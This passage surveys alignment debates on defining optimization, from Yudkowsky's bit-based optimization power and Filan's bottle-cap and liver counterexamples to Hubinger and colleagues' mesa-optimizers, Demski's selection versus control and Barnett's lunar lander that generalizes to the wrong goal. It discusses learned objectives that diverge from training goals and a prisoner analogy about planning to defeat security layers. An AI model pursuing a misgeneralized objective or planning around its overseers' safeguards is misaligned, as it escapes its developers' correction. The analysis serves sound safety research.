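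The choice of baseline can change the score greatly. Suppose an ordering ranks outcomes by how low the water lies in a valley. If every arrangement of the water over the landscape is equally likely, a lake on the valley floor is extremely improbable and scores a huge number of bits. If the baseline is what water does when nobody interferes, the lake scores almost nothing. Yudkowsky's posts support both baselines, since his recipe refers to random selection and his account of surprise refers to what would happen without optimization. The LessWrong wiki's summary, which MinibearRex quoted in 2012, uses only the second, asking how improbable it is that the goals would be fulfilled if the process were not present. That is close to the counterfactual definition from the first section.

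### Armstrong's two posts of 2012

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the measure in *How to measure optimisation power* (May 2012). He asked what exactly a million random tries means, and objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He argued that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a strength of the measure, because in such a case there isn't much room for improvement.

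As an alternative, Armstrong proposed taking measures he had designed to limit an AI's impact on the world and using them to detect large deviations from the status quo. In an example from the comments on Yudkowsky's post, an AI's only goal is to ensure that a certain coin does not land heads on its next toss. Yudkowsky's measure gives this AI at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast power station around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. Armstrong's alternative would give the AI a very high score. But an asteroid strike would also score very high, so the alternative measures how much something changes the world without showing whether that thing is optimizing.

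When the discussion under the post returned to effort, one critic repeated that exhaustive search would win. Armstrong replied that an AI that somebody will smash in a year gets nothing from a search that takes longer. The score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and available time, not to an algorithm in the abstract. The critic largely conceded the point.

Armstrong returned to the measure in June 2012 with a more detailed analysis. He accepted that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances. He was less comfortable with the effect of goals. A system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet scores higher than the same system would if its goal were to write one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second goal plausibly makes it more dangerous. He also credited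 Tyler with observing that a larger space inflates the score. For example, an agent that wants to print the smallest non-negative whole number will print 0, which scores about 33 bits on a printer limited to ten digits and about 66 bits on one limited to twenty.

He then tested the comparison with entropy. Optimization power behaves like entropy when a system optimizes independent processes, because the bits add up, but not when the result is uncertain. With eight equally likely outcomes valued from 0 to 7, the best is worth 3 bits, the second best 2 bits, and the one with value 4 1 bit. If a system has an even chance of producing the best outcome or the one with value 4, the rule for entropy would average the two scores and add one bit for the uncertainty, for a total of 3 bits. That can't be right, because producing the best outcome with certainty is also worth 3 bits.

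Dropping the extra bit doesn't help. The gamble then scores 2 bits, the same as getting the second-best outcome for certain. If the value of the best outcome rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes much better than the certain second best. If the value of the second best then rises to ten trillion minus one, the certain outcome becomes much better than the gamble. Neither change affects the ranking of the eight outcomes, so the scores stay the same. Yudkowsky had already noted that judging uncertain outcomes requires a utility function, which records how much better one outcome is than another, and later versions of the measure include one.

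Armstrong's deepest worry was about the baseline. Calling eight outcomes equally likely can only mean that they would be equally likely without the system, but the outcome it achieves occurs in a world that contains it. To compare the two, someone has to decide when a world with the system and a world without it count as the same "apart from" the system. That is hard if the system has large effects, and some of the worlds being compared are ones it would never have allowed. Armstrong thought the comparison would need some form of *coarse-graining*, which means ignoring certain differences so that two worlds count as one outcome, but he did not work out which differences to ignore.

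The parking example has the same gap. Without the driver, nobody parks her car, and none of the eight outcomes happens. A bottle cap is easier to assess because someone can leave it off and change almost nothing else in the kitchen. By that comparison, the cap scores well.

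## The bottle cap and the liver as counterexamples, 2018

In his blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (31 August 2018), the alignment researcher Daniel Filan agreed that a bottle cap scores well by that comparison, and concluded that the comparison is a bad test. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, came up with the example while the two were discussing definitions of optimization.

Filan had in mind cases like the engineer's, where the controller is a neural network, and wanted a definition that she could check against its source code before running it. He rejected any definition that depends on whether people can predict a system without assuming a goal, because anyone with the source code can predict it that way.

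### The counterfactual definition

Filan argued mainly against the *counterfactual definition*, which requires the objective function to reach much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did some other random thing.

Comparing a system with its absence can give a different result from comparing it with a scrambled version. If nobody holds the wheel of a car on a straight road, the car may stay in its lane for several seconds, but someone who turns the wheel at random will leave the lane almost at once. A careful driver therefore achieves more compared with a random driver than with no driver. For a bottle cap, the choice of comparison matters less, since a missing cap and a randomly shaped lump of plastic both leave the bottle open.

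Filan counted Yudkowsky's measure as a definition of this type, which is fair if the baseline is what would happen without the optimizer. He also named Caspar Oesterheld, and probably had in mind the formula in Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015). That formula had an ethical purpose. Preference utilitarians hold that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and economists who formalize this view usually start with a list of agents and what each one wants. A physical model doesn't come with such a list, so Oesterheld needed a rule for working out the preferences of a physical object. He used cellular automata, which are simple model worlds made of cells that each hold one of a few values and change in steps according to a fixed rule. An object in such a world is a pattern of values on some finite set of cells.

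Oesterheld began with how someone might study a very odd organism. They could put it in different environments and see which quantities it increases. But some quantities increase anyway. Entropy goes up in almost any environment, with or without the organism, so its increase is no sign that the organism wants it. Other candidate goals are implausible because they are so complicated or specific. He combined these considerations using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence:

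P(*u* | object) = P(object | *u*) × P(*u*) ÷ P(object)

*u* is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world. P(*u*) is its probability before anyone looks at the object, and Oesterheld suggested making this probability higher for functions that take fewer symbols to describe. P(object | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize *u* would pick this object. P(object) is the total probability of the object being picked, summed across all utility functions.

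Suppose 1,000 shapes of plastic would fit on top of a bottle, 4 of them would seal it, and the bottle has one of those 4. To keep the sum short, assume the chooser either wanted the water to stay in (1 per cent likely beforehand) or didn't care (99 per cent). Someone who wanted the water in would pick this shape one time in 4, and someone who didn't care would pick it one time in 1,000. The formula gives 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.00099), or about 72 per cent, as the probability that the chooser wanted the water in. If 500 of the shapes would seal the bottle, the probability rises from 1 per cent to only 2 per cent, and if all 1,000 would, it stays at 1 per cent, which is what happens with entropy. The formula is close to the counterfactual definition because an object gets credit only for doing better than what might have been there instead.

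One step in the formula also leads to the trouble with bottle caps. Oesterheld held that an object has no true intentions beyond its physical structure. To make sense of the probabilities, he equated the claim that *u* is the object's goal with the claim that maximizing *u* was the goal of an entity that chose the object. Somebody did choose the cap to keep the water in, so the formula assigns the designer's goal to the cap and can't distinguish an optimized thing from an optimizing one. Oesterheld expected meaningless objects to match only constant utility functions, which express no preferences, but the cap matches the goal of keeping water in much better. He did warn that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the results, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula in full.

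### Ten bits for a bottle cap

Yudkowsky's measure gives the cap a definite score once we specify what would happen to an open bottle. If we divide the water into ten equal portions, and each independently has an even chance of still being there after a month, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. All ten portions remain in only one of them, but with the cap on, all ten always remain. If the ordering ranks outcomes by how much water is left, the cap scores log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. If one portion had escaped, 11 of the 1,024 outcomes would have been at least as good, and the score would have been about 6.5 bits. An objective function that counts the remaining portions is also higher with the cap, at 10 compared with an average of 5 without it.

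The cap's score of ten bits depends partly on how the water is divided, how it might be lost, and what the cap is compared with. Dividing the water into twenty portions, each with the same even chance, would double the score. If the only danger is that someone knocks the bottle over and empties it, the portions aren't independent, and an even chance of that happening gives a score of 1 bit. Filan also mentioned comparing the cap with a lid that has a hole in it. If that lid keeps each portion with probability three quarters, the intact cap scores about 4.2 bits. The score is above zero in all these versions, so the definition still counts the cap as an optimizer.

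Filan objected that the cap is only a rigid object, designed by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay in the bottle. The cap does make ten bits of difference, but so would a rock of the right shape that happened to fall on the bottle, and in that case no optimizer would be involved.

### The defence from simplicity

Filan conceded that the cap "isn't an incredibly compelling counterexample", because it fails Yudkowsky's second condition, which requires that no better description make it unnecessary to talk about optimization. "A rigid object of this shape, screwed onto the neck" is a short description, and it predicts that the water stays in when the bottle tips and runs out when someone drills through the side. "It wants the water to stay in" is no shorter and, taken literally, gives the wrong prediction for the drilled bottle. The cap is therefore not an optimizer, for the same reason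 that the coin that always lands heads is not one.

A comment by Yudkowsky on *Measuring Optimization Power* supports the defence. He wrote that we find it more natural to talk about optimized performance on many problems than on one, because the goal of a single problem may be no shorter to state than the output. A bottle cap solves one problem, always in the same way, while Deep Blue faces a new problem in every position, and the goal of winning covers them all.

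Filan was uncomfortable with the defence anyway, because he thought a system could fall short of its objective in complicated ways, be easy to predict from its source code, and still be an optimizer. For example, a chess program might search four moves ahead but, because of a bug, always treat its own rook as worthless when it stands in a corner. We could predict every move from the source code, including the blunders, but only some of them by assuming that the program is trying to win. The mechanical description is better, so the program is not an optimizer by Yudkowsky's condition, even though it compares thousands of continuations before every move and picks the one that scores highest.

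One commenter took the opposite position, that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. He compared a bacterium to the bubbles in a pot of boiling water. Bubbles appear, travel along a pressure gradient, grow, split, merge and vanish at the surface, so from outside they resemble living things. He said we don't treat them as agents because we know how they work and can make more whenever we like.

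Filan replied that even if he fully understood a physical system running the UCB algorithm and could reproduce it at will, it would still seem to him like an optimization algorithm. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a family of rules for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. In a common version, a gambler with two slot machines adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, and the bonus is larger for a machine he has played less. Suppose machine A has averaged 60 cents over 90 plays, and machine B 40 cents over 10 plays. If no payout exceeds a dollar, the bonuses are about 32 cents and 96 cents, which bring the totals to 92 cents for A and 136 cents for B, so he plays B next. B's average is lower, but ten plays are too few to rely on. As he keeps playing, the rule sends him more and more often to whichever machine pays better. Anyone with a pocket calculator can predict each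 choice, but that doesn't make the rule any worse at finding the better machine.

### The liver and the bank balance

The simplicity defence works against the cap, so Filan looked for a case it would not cover and chose his own liver. If his liver were absent or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money, and his bank balance would be much lower. Holding the rest of the body fixed, he also found it hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would lead to a much higher balance. Almost any other arrangement of the same cells would leave him dead, so the liver would score an enormous number of bits for its effect on his balance. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

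The simplicity defence is harder to apply here, because the liver is a complex physical system and nobody has a short mechanical account of everything it does. Filan thought it more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies metabolites, makes proteins and produces substances needed for digestion. But he admitted that this describes its behaviour less precisely than the account about money.

A commenter didn't see why the list of the liver's jobs is less precise. Presumably the list leaves out how much of each protein the liver should make, and when. "Whatever keeps the owner earning, given how the rest of the body works" determines both in principle, since a liver that made too little of a clotting protein would put his income at risk. The description in terms of money is therefore short and covers a great deal, while the mechanical alternatives are either long or vague. By Yudkowsky's conditions,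 it seems we should call the liver an optimizer of the bank balance.

The liver argument is weaker than it first appears, because health explains what livers do better than money does. Suppose a retired woman spends 300 dollars a month more than her pension and draws the difference from her savings. Each further month of life lowers her balance by 300 dollars, but her liver works exactly as before. The goal of keeping its owner healthy fits both her liver and Filan's, while the goal of raising its owner's bank balance fits only his. Someone who defends Yudkowsky's conditions can therefore reject the money goal. They would still have to call the liver a health optimizer, but that is much less absurd, since a liver stores sugar when the blood has too much and releases it when the blood has too little. The counterfactual definition is thus wrong to count the cap as an optimizer at all, whereas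 its main mistake about the liver is what the liver optimizes for.

Filan explained the connection between livers and money without treating the liver as a maximizer. Evolution is something like an optimizer for organisms that reproduce a lot, and the abilities that help people reproduce also help them earn money. The liver sort of optimizes some aspects of digestion, which people need in order to earn. These facts explain a high bank balance even if nothing in the liver has to do with banks.

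### A definition for the source code

Filan said he didn't know of a better theory of optimization, but thought that one should involve the internal details of the algorithm that a physical system implements. His example was gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases an objective function fastest. He could tell that it is an optimization algorithm because each step improves the objective a bit.

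The objective −(*x* − 3)² is highest at *x* = 3. Suppose a procedure starts at *x* = 0 and moves each time by a tenth of the slope. The slope at 0 is 6, so *x* moves to 0.6 and the objective rises from −9 to −5.76. The next step takes *x* to 1.08 and the objective to about −3.69. We can tell that this will continue without running the procedure, because the slope is −2(*x* − 3) and so every step shrinks the distance from 3 to 80 per cent of what it was. Filan wanted this kind of check, since one purpose of defining optimization is to help people avoid running systems that optimize.

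A neural network doesn't come with a line of code that states its objective, so the engineer would first have to find out whether some part of the network works like one. An internal criterion modelled on gradient ascent may also count a marble as an optimizer. A marble sinking through thick syrup down the side of a bowl moves at a speed roughly proportional to the slope, so it carries out something close to gradient descent on its own height. Anyone using the criterion would have to give a reason to treat the marble differently from gradient ascent, or else accept it as an optimizer, as Dovetail does.

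Filan later reviewed his own post and stood by it. He said it rested on the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought its main contribution was to ask for a definition that avoids the counterexamples, ideally one that lets people determine whether a controller is an optimizer by examining it without running it. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one. He concluded that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation, and that any value it had came from changing how other people thought about optimization. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors featured the bottle cap in a 2019 paper that defines an optimizer by its internal search.

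### Replies from readers

One reader pointed out that the cap and the liver are both products of powerful optimizers with relevant goals, and was surprised that nobody had already said so. He suggested keeping the counterfactual test but concluding only that a system that passes is *downstream from* an optimizer of the objective. The system would not have to be an optimizer itself. This gives the right answer for the cap, because people who wanted water to stay in bottles designed it.

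Filan replied that the modified test also has false positives. Without the earth's crust there would be no Holiday Inns, and without natural selection there would be nobody to build them. Under the modified test, the crust and natural selection would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, and the liver would be downstream from an optimizer of his income. The reader then added that the system must also be *causally* downstream, meaning that the optimizer helped bring it about. This excludes the crust, which formed long before anyone built hotels, but it may not exclude the liver. If someone drinks less to keep a well-paid job, the state of their liver is partly a result of their efforts to earn money.

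Even if someone found the right extra conditions, the suggestion would not help the engineer. She already knows that her controller is downstream from an optimizer, because she ran the training process herself.

A reader next proposed using *mediation* to identify the goal, treating the liver as a health optimizer because it affects the bank balance only through health. If we could change the liver while holding the person's health fixed, the bank balance would not move, so health is the better candidate for the goal. But if we changed the liver while holding the composition of the blood fixed, health would hardly move either, which makes blood a better candidate than health. The same reasoning leads from blood to particular chemical reactions. The reader saw that without some penalty for complexity, everything would count as maximizing its own specific physical effects, much like Dovetail's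 stone.

He proposed measuring complexity relative to the concepts people already have. A layperson would need a lot of new information to describe in detail what the liver does, and might as well call it a health optimizer. A medical scientist already knows the relevant concepts, so the detailed description is simple for her and plainly better. The proposal gives sensible answers in both cases, but it makes the liver's goal depend on who is describing it, and that dependence was one of Filan's reasons for looking inside the system. It also doesn't address the bottle cap, which affects the water directly.

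Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap whose purpose is to stay on its bottle, with manufacturing arms to help. Humans could not expect to get it off, and he considered it an optimizer. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. In his view, something is a genuine optimizer because it achieves its result in many more environments, including ones where someone is working against it. This is close to Braithwaite's plasticity, but it also includes environments with opponents.

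Someone asked in reply how he was counting and weighting the circumstances. One can easily find tasks at which a boulder outperforms a human under the circumstances likely to arise. For example, if the task is to stay in the same field for a century, the boulder succeeds through storms, droughts and wars, while few people would succeed even in peacetime. Counting the environments in which it succeeds therefore gives the boulder a high score for doing nothing. Unlike the boulder, the superintelligent cap would act differently in different environments, such as by reinforcing the bottle against a drill or cooling it against a flame, but a count of successes doesn't include that difference.

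A further proposal was that an optimizer needs some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible behaviours that affect the system, and a connection from awareness to behaviour that tends to increase an objective function. The reader who suggested this applied these requirements to the examples. The bottle cap has no senses and can do only one thing. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account, and blood is a very poor proxy for money. Bubbles in boiling water would be optimizers for finding lower pressure only if we say that they could move some other way, and he was content to leave that case fuzzy.

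This proposal handles both of Filan's counterexamples, and someone can partly check it by looking inside a system for sensors and moving parts. Bubbles are a more serious problem than he allowed, because a mechanism that always responds to the same input in the same way has an "option" only in the sense that a different input would have produced a different response, which is as true of bubbles as of thermostats and chess programs. The proposal also helps little with the case that worried Filan. Every controller takes in percepts and returns actions, so every controller has senses and a choice of behaviours. The engineer is left with the original question of whether the connection between them tends to increase some objective.

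### A Go player with a master behind him

Filan's 2018 examples are false positives. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), he added a false negative, borrowing a type of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, so she seems responsible even though she would have shot him either way.

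Filan imagines himself in a similar position, playing Go. He is playing well, imagining what would follow from various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. Behind him, without his knowledge, stands Shin Jinseo, one of the strongest players in the world, who will take over and play even better if Filan starts to play badly, dies or vanishes. If Filan wins 70 per cent of such games and Shin would win 99 per cent, removing or scrambling Filan raises his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points. The counterfactual definition therefore does not count him as optimizing for winning, and even suggests that he is optimizing to lose. Lowering the threshold for how much improvement counts would not help, because Filan's presence makes winning less likely, whereas a chess program that always loses to stronger opponents makes no difference to the result.

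He noted that other definitions handle the case better. He thought the one in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) would count him as optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

A commenter was not sure that the counterexample succeeds. He argued that if Filan's ultimate goal was for his side to win, then failing to let Shin play was a shortcoming in his optimization. But Filan may have been optimizing for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun, and doing well by that standard. The commenter recognized that this kind of reply can be used to excuse anything, including Dovetail's stone. He therefore proposed requiring that the goals we attribute be simple in some background language, such as ordinary human concepts. He credited the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy with a mathematical version of this idea.

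Requiring goals to be simple excludes playing exactly these 120 moves, which takes a long list to state, but not "winning by himself". That goal causes a different problem because it mentions the player. If a goal may refer to the system in question, almost any system passes the counterfactual test. For example, the water can't be *held in by the cap* without the cap, and that goal is as simple as the player's.

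The commenter's own worry was about agents who are mistaken, as Filan is when he doesn't know that Shin is there. He imagined another Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with a single button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and have given her plenty of convincing proof. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly, but it actually destroys them. A simple version of Kosoy's criterion would imply that her goal is to destroy paintings.

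To avoid that conclusion, we could consider all the worlds in which Alice might have received the same evidence. In most of them the button does create paintings, so pressing it is a good policy for someone who loves them. But this requires a *prior*, the probabilities of the different worlds before any evidence comes in. If we use one fixed prior for everybody, agents who started with different expectations will look foolish. We could instead extract Alice's own prior from her mind, which the commenter considered part of the unsolved problem of *ontology identification*, or working out how an agent represents the world. Her behaviour alone would not reveal her prior, because a woman who hated paintings and knew the truth about the button would press it just as often.

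## Optimizers defined by internal search, 2019

About nine months after Filan asked for a definition based on a system's internal workings, Hubinger, van Merwijk and three other alignment researchers proposed one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective function, and if it explicitly represents that function internally. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it physically runs, so two systems may always behave identically even though only one is an optimizer.

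The route planner in a car is an optimizer by this definition. Its search space is the set of routes from the driver's house to the airport. It searches by calculating the travel time of many routes and keeping the fastest. Its objective function is the code that adds up the minutes for each stretch of road, and anyone who opens the program can find that code and change it. If someone replaced minutes with tolls, the same search would return the route with the lowest tolls. A printed card with directions to the airport might send the driver along the same roads, but it contains no alternative routes and no rule for comparing them.

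Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap holds water in without running any optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the designer, who searched through possible tools. The researchers use "purpose" for what a system was optimized to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Every AI system has a purpose, but many may have no goal. An image classifier generally has none. Training adjusted its weights to reduce mistakes, but the finished network just turns pixels into a label.

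The definition also handles the cases that caused trouble in 2018. A liver doesn't compare candidate actions, so it doesn't optimize its owner's money or health. The chess program that treats a cornered rook as worthless is still an optimizer because it searches. Filan is also optimizing when he plays Go, regardless of who is standing behind him.

### Training processes that produce optimizers

The engineer's training process is an optimizer by this definition because it searches possible network weights for those that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. If the trained controller also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the *mesa-objective*. Hubinger told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" comes from Greek and is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer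 is one level above the base optimizer, and its task is to produce good optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is one level below, and it searches only because searching helps with some other task. The term refers to the whole network and does not imply that there is a smaller agent inside it.

Training, not a programmer, produces the mesa-objective. The resulting objective leads to good results in the situations training covers, but it can differ from the base objective elsewhere. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward by reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well. If the doors are later blue and some other objects are red, the red-seeking agent will efficiently go to the wrong objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of closing the gap between the base objective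 and the mesa-objective *inner alignment*, and the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want *outer alignment*.

They also tried to work out when training would favour a controller that searches. They measured optimization power in bits, as Yudkowsky did. Suppose that an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that the base optimizer has *P* bits to spend. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building an algorithm that does *x* bits of optimizing for itself whenever it meets a situation. It divides the rest among the *N* situations by tuning the controller for each of them in advance. Each situation then gets

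(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x* bits,

and the model assumes that the base optimizer picks the *x* that makes this total largest.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 5*x*². With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is *x* = 1, and each situation gets 100.5 bits, compared with 100 if the controller does no optimizing of its own. With 100 kinds, the best choice is *x* = 10. Building the search takes 500 bits, and the other 500 provide 5 bits per situation. The search adds 10, for a total of 15, compared with 10 without it. Search is more useful in varied environments because the controller can direct all of it at the situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable.

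Their other main argument is about compression. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general method for solving any maze can be quite short. A training process biased toward short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) counters that search takes computation and memory that a network of fixed size could otherwise use to run a better policy. It adds that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't favour short programs strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance, and thought that most machine learning systems of 2019 did most of their optimizing during training.

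### What a brick optimizes

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the objective that a system appears to optimize, judging by what it does. More formally, it is what perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of an objective from observed behaviour, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, including bricks and bottle caps. A brick's can be a function that gives 1 if the brick does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The brick always scores 1, but we learn nothing about bricks from this. Dovetail's stone, which perfectly optimizes for lying in its field, has an objective of the same kind.

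The two objectives can differ even in a real optimizer. If the database in the car's route planner wrongly lists a speed of 5 kilometres an hour on a certain bridge, someone who saw only the planner's routes might conclude that it aims to avoid bridges or take scenic detours. If a training process had produced the planner, its mesa-objective would still be the shortest travel time. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behaviour to be more coherent than a brick's, since the optimizer systematically selects outputs that score well on one objective. They also expect that objective to remain a better guide to its behaviour than the base objective when circumstances change.

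*Risks from Learned Optimization* qualifies the definition considerably in a footnote. Its ultimate concern is a system that optimizes for something coherent but unsafe. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and considers this reasonable, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Search would not be sufficient if a system searched well but for a different thing each time. It would not be necessary if a system could steer reliably towards a bad outcome without comparing alternatives. Most of the later criticism has been about systems of this second kind, which the definition leaves out.

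### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who had thought of the bottle-cap counterexample, responded in June 2019 with *Selection vs Control*. He argued that people use "optimizer" for two very different things and that Hubinger and colleagues had defined only one of them.

He calls that one *selection*. A selection process constructs a candidate, evaluates it, and tries again, and only the final output matters. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a solution and accepts changes for the worse less and less often. In *control*, by contrast, a system gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile must turn sensor signals into fin movements, and each movement affects which paths remain open.

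The difference helps explain why Yudkowsky's measure worked better in some cases than in others. A program that picks a train from a timetable has explicit candidates and an explicit objective, so we can compare its choice with a random one. For a missile, the "space of possibilities" consists of flights that never took place, and someone has to decide which of them to count. The missile may not contain an objective either, in which case someone has to infer or supply one. Armstrong's difficulty in choosing a baseline therefore arises mostly in cases of control.

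Demski listed systems that increasingly resemble agents. The last column applies the 2019 definition to each.

| System | How it works | Internal search? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | It has no meaningful sensors or moving parts | No |
| Thermostat | It senses the temperature and corrects it | No |
| Plant | It works like a very complex thermostat, with no apparent stored target | No |
| Guided missile | It may track its target with a simple model, but probably sets its course by formula | No |
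| Chess program | It evaluates a great many moves before playing one | Yes |

Demski thought it made sense to exclude the cap. He was less happy to exclude the plant, which achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, and thought systems become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program. He suggested that someone might invent a measure of control power that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one. Nagel had looked for much the same thing, but wanted a dividing line rather than a score.

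Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller in the actual game because it can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by selection. Demski considered search inside a controller the best known way to build a powerful one. Selection can also involve control. A good search algorithm has to decide which candidate to test next, and that decision is a control problem because every test takes time.

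A controller's internal search usually runs on a model of the world, so the model's accuracy limits how good the result can be. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) illustrates a related distinction with a pile of rocks. Someone can compare the rocks directly on a balance scale, or weigh each one, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The first method needs only a working balance, while the second can also fail because of a corrupted entry or a mix-up over which rock a row refers to.

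Demski tried several ways to make his distinction between selection and control exact, and found a problem with each. Perfect feedback doesn't separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and gradient descent with noisy feedback is still selection. He also considered whether earlier choices affect later options, but this test gives the wrong answer for slot machines that pay out at the same rate whatever the gambler did before. Demski counts the gambler's problem as control because the gambler wins or loses money on every play. On this view, the UCB rule, which Filan had offered as a clear example of an optimization algorithm, solves a control problem.

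The best criterion he found for separating selection from control was whether only the end result matters, as in a training run, or every step does, as on a live website. But natural selection is obviously selection in his sense, and it doesn't depend only on an end result. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, so a chess program is best analysed both ways, though he wrote that he was probably still somewhat confused.

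### Steering without search

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, Matthew Barnett, another alignment researcher, argued that the definition excludes people, whom Hubinger and colleagues had used as their main example of mesa-optimizers. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, while we pursue objectives of our own, and some of us decide not to have children. Barnett argued that people do most of their optimizing implicitly. When someone walks to the shops or chats to a neighbour, the brain considers at most three or four alternatives, and heuristics have already done most of the optimizing by then. He also doubted that anyone could extract a consistent objective function from a brain, which he took the word "explicit" to require.

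One reader objected that people sometimes do optimize explicitly, for instance when they are trying to get out of debt, and argued that doing so occasionally is enough to matter. In the reader's example, a prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. A prisoner who would leave only if he found every door open has a 99.999 per cent chance of staying inside. Another prisoner behaves the same way for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour on an escape plan, and he will arrange for all five layers to fail at once. The prison's architect should therefore treat him like a man who plans his escape all day. This seems a good answer about people, provided that the planning hour really involves an explicit objective.

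Barnett's other examples do not depend on how brains work. In one, a small neural network plays a simple game in which going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network follows the wall until it sees a key, then moves towards it. From outside, the network seems to be working out how to get as many keys as possible, but it only applies this rule.

The other example, in Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search*, is a lunar lander. Two flags mark a proper landing pad, but in training every pad is also red, so the agent learns to go by the colour. If red ground is to its left, it sets the left thruster to 45 per cent and the right one to 50. If red ground is to its right, it reverses these settings, and if red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35. On its first real mission, the pad is blue and a red crater is nearby, and the lander steers competently into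 the crater. It never compares or scores landing sites, so the definition excludes it, although the engineer would certainly want to know about this failure before launch.

Barnett imagined a much more capable agent of the same type, with a long list of "if the world is like this, do that" rules that could call subroutines for proving theorems or finding the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines might search, but the failure would still come from the outer list of rules misclassifying the situation.

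Hubinger replied that such an agent fits his framework because it is optimizing for an objective that depends on the situation. He considered piecewise objectives natural and easy to interpret, and he suspected that an agent needs search to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. Barnett asked him to imagine a person who must become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could describe this person as maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but it is simpler to say that he follows an instruction. We could likewise describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of producing whatever its code produces. Barnett's argument is stronger in the case of the lander, because an objective built from the lander's rules is hardly more informative than the brick's.

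The dispute affects how the engineer should inspect her controller. If dangerous networks contain explicit objectives, she can look for one with *interpretability* tools, which help show what happens inside a network. If her controller is like the lander, it has no explicit objective to find, and finding none would falsely reassure her. Hubinger was more worried about agents whose objectives change through their own optimizing, as people's seem to, because those objectives would be much harder to interpret.

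One of Hubinger's co-authors accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that talk of mesa-optimization is too specific for the practical worry, and separated two claims that the 2019 paper had not distinguished. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are optimizers in the sense of the definition, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it, which makes sense on almost any account of goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) goes further in the same direction and defines the failure without the structural assumptions of Hubinger and colleagues.

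In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski instead proposed a wider term, *mesa-controller*, for a trained model with any strategy that effectively steers towards an objective. Mesa-controllers include *mesa-searchers*, which run an internal optimization algorithm, as well as models that act like thermostats and models that have memorized a number of useful interventions. He argued that if a searcher and a non-searcher are equally effective, they are equally worrying, because the consequences are the same. If models that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, they are easier to guard against, but that is no reason to leave them out.

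Richard Ngo, another researcher, pointed out that the definition, now widened to cover the lander, also includes any highly competent policy. A system that answers questions very well would be a mesa-controller even if it never tried to bring anything about. Demski responded by excluding systems that are *totally myopic*, roughly those that care only about the present answer and do not steer the world in any direction, but he wasn't sure how to define total myopia. One commenter suggested replacing the term "mesa-controller" with "competent policy".

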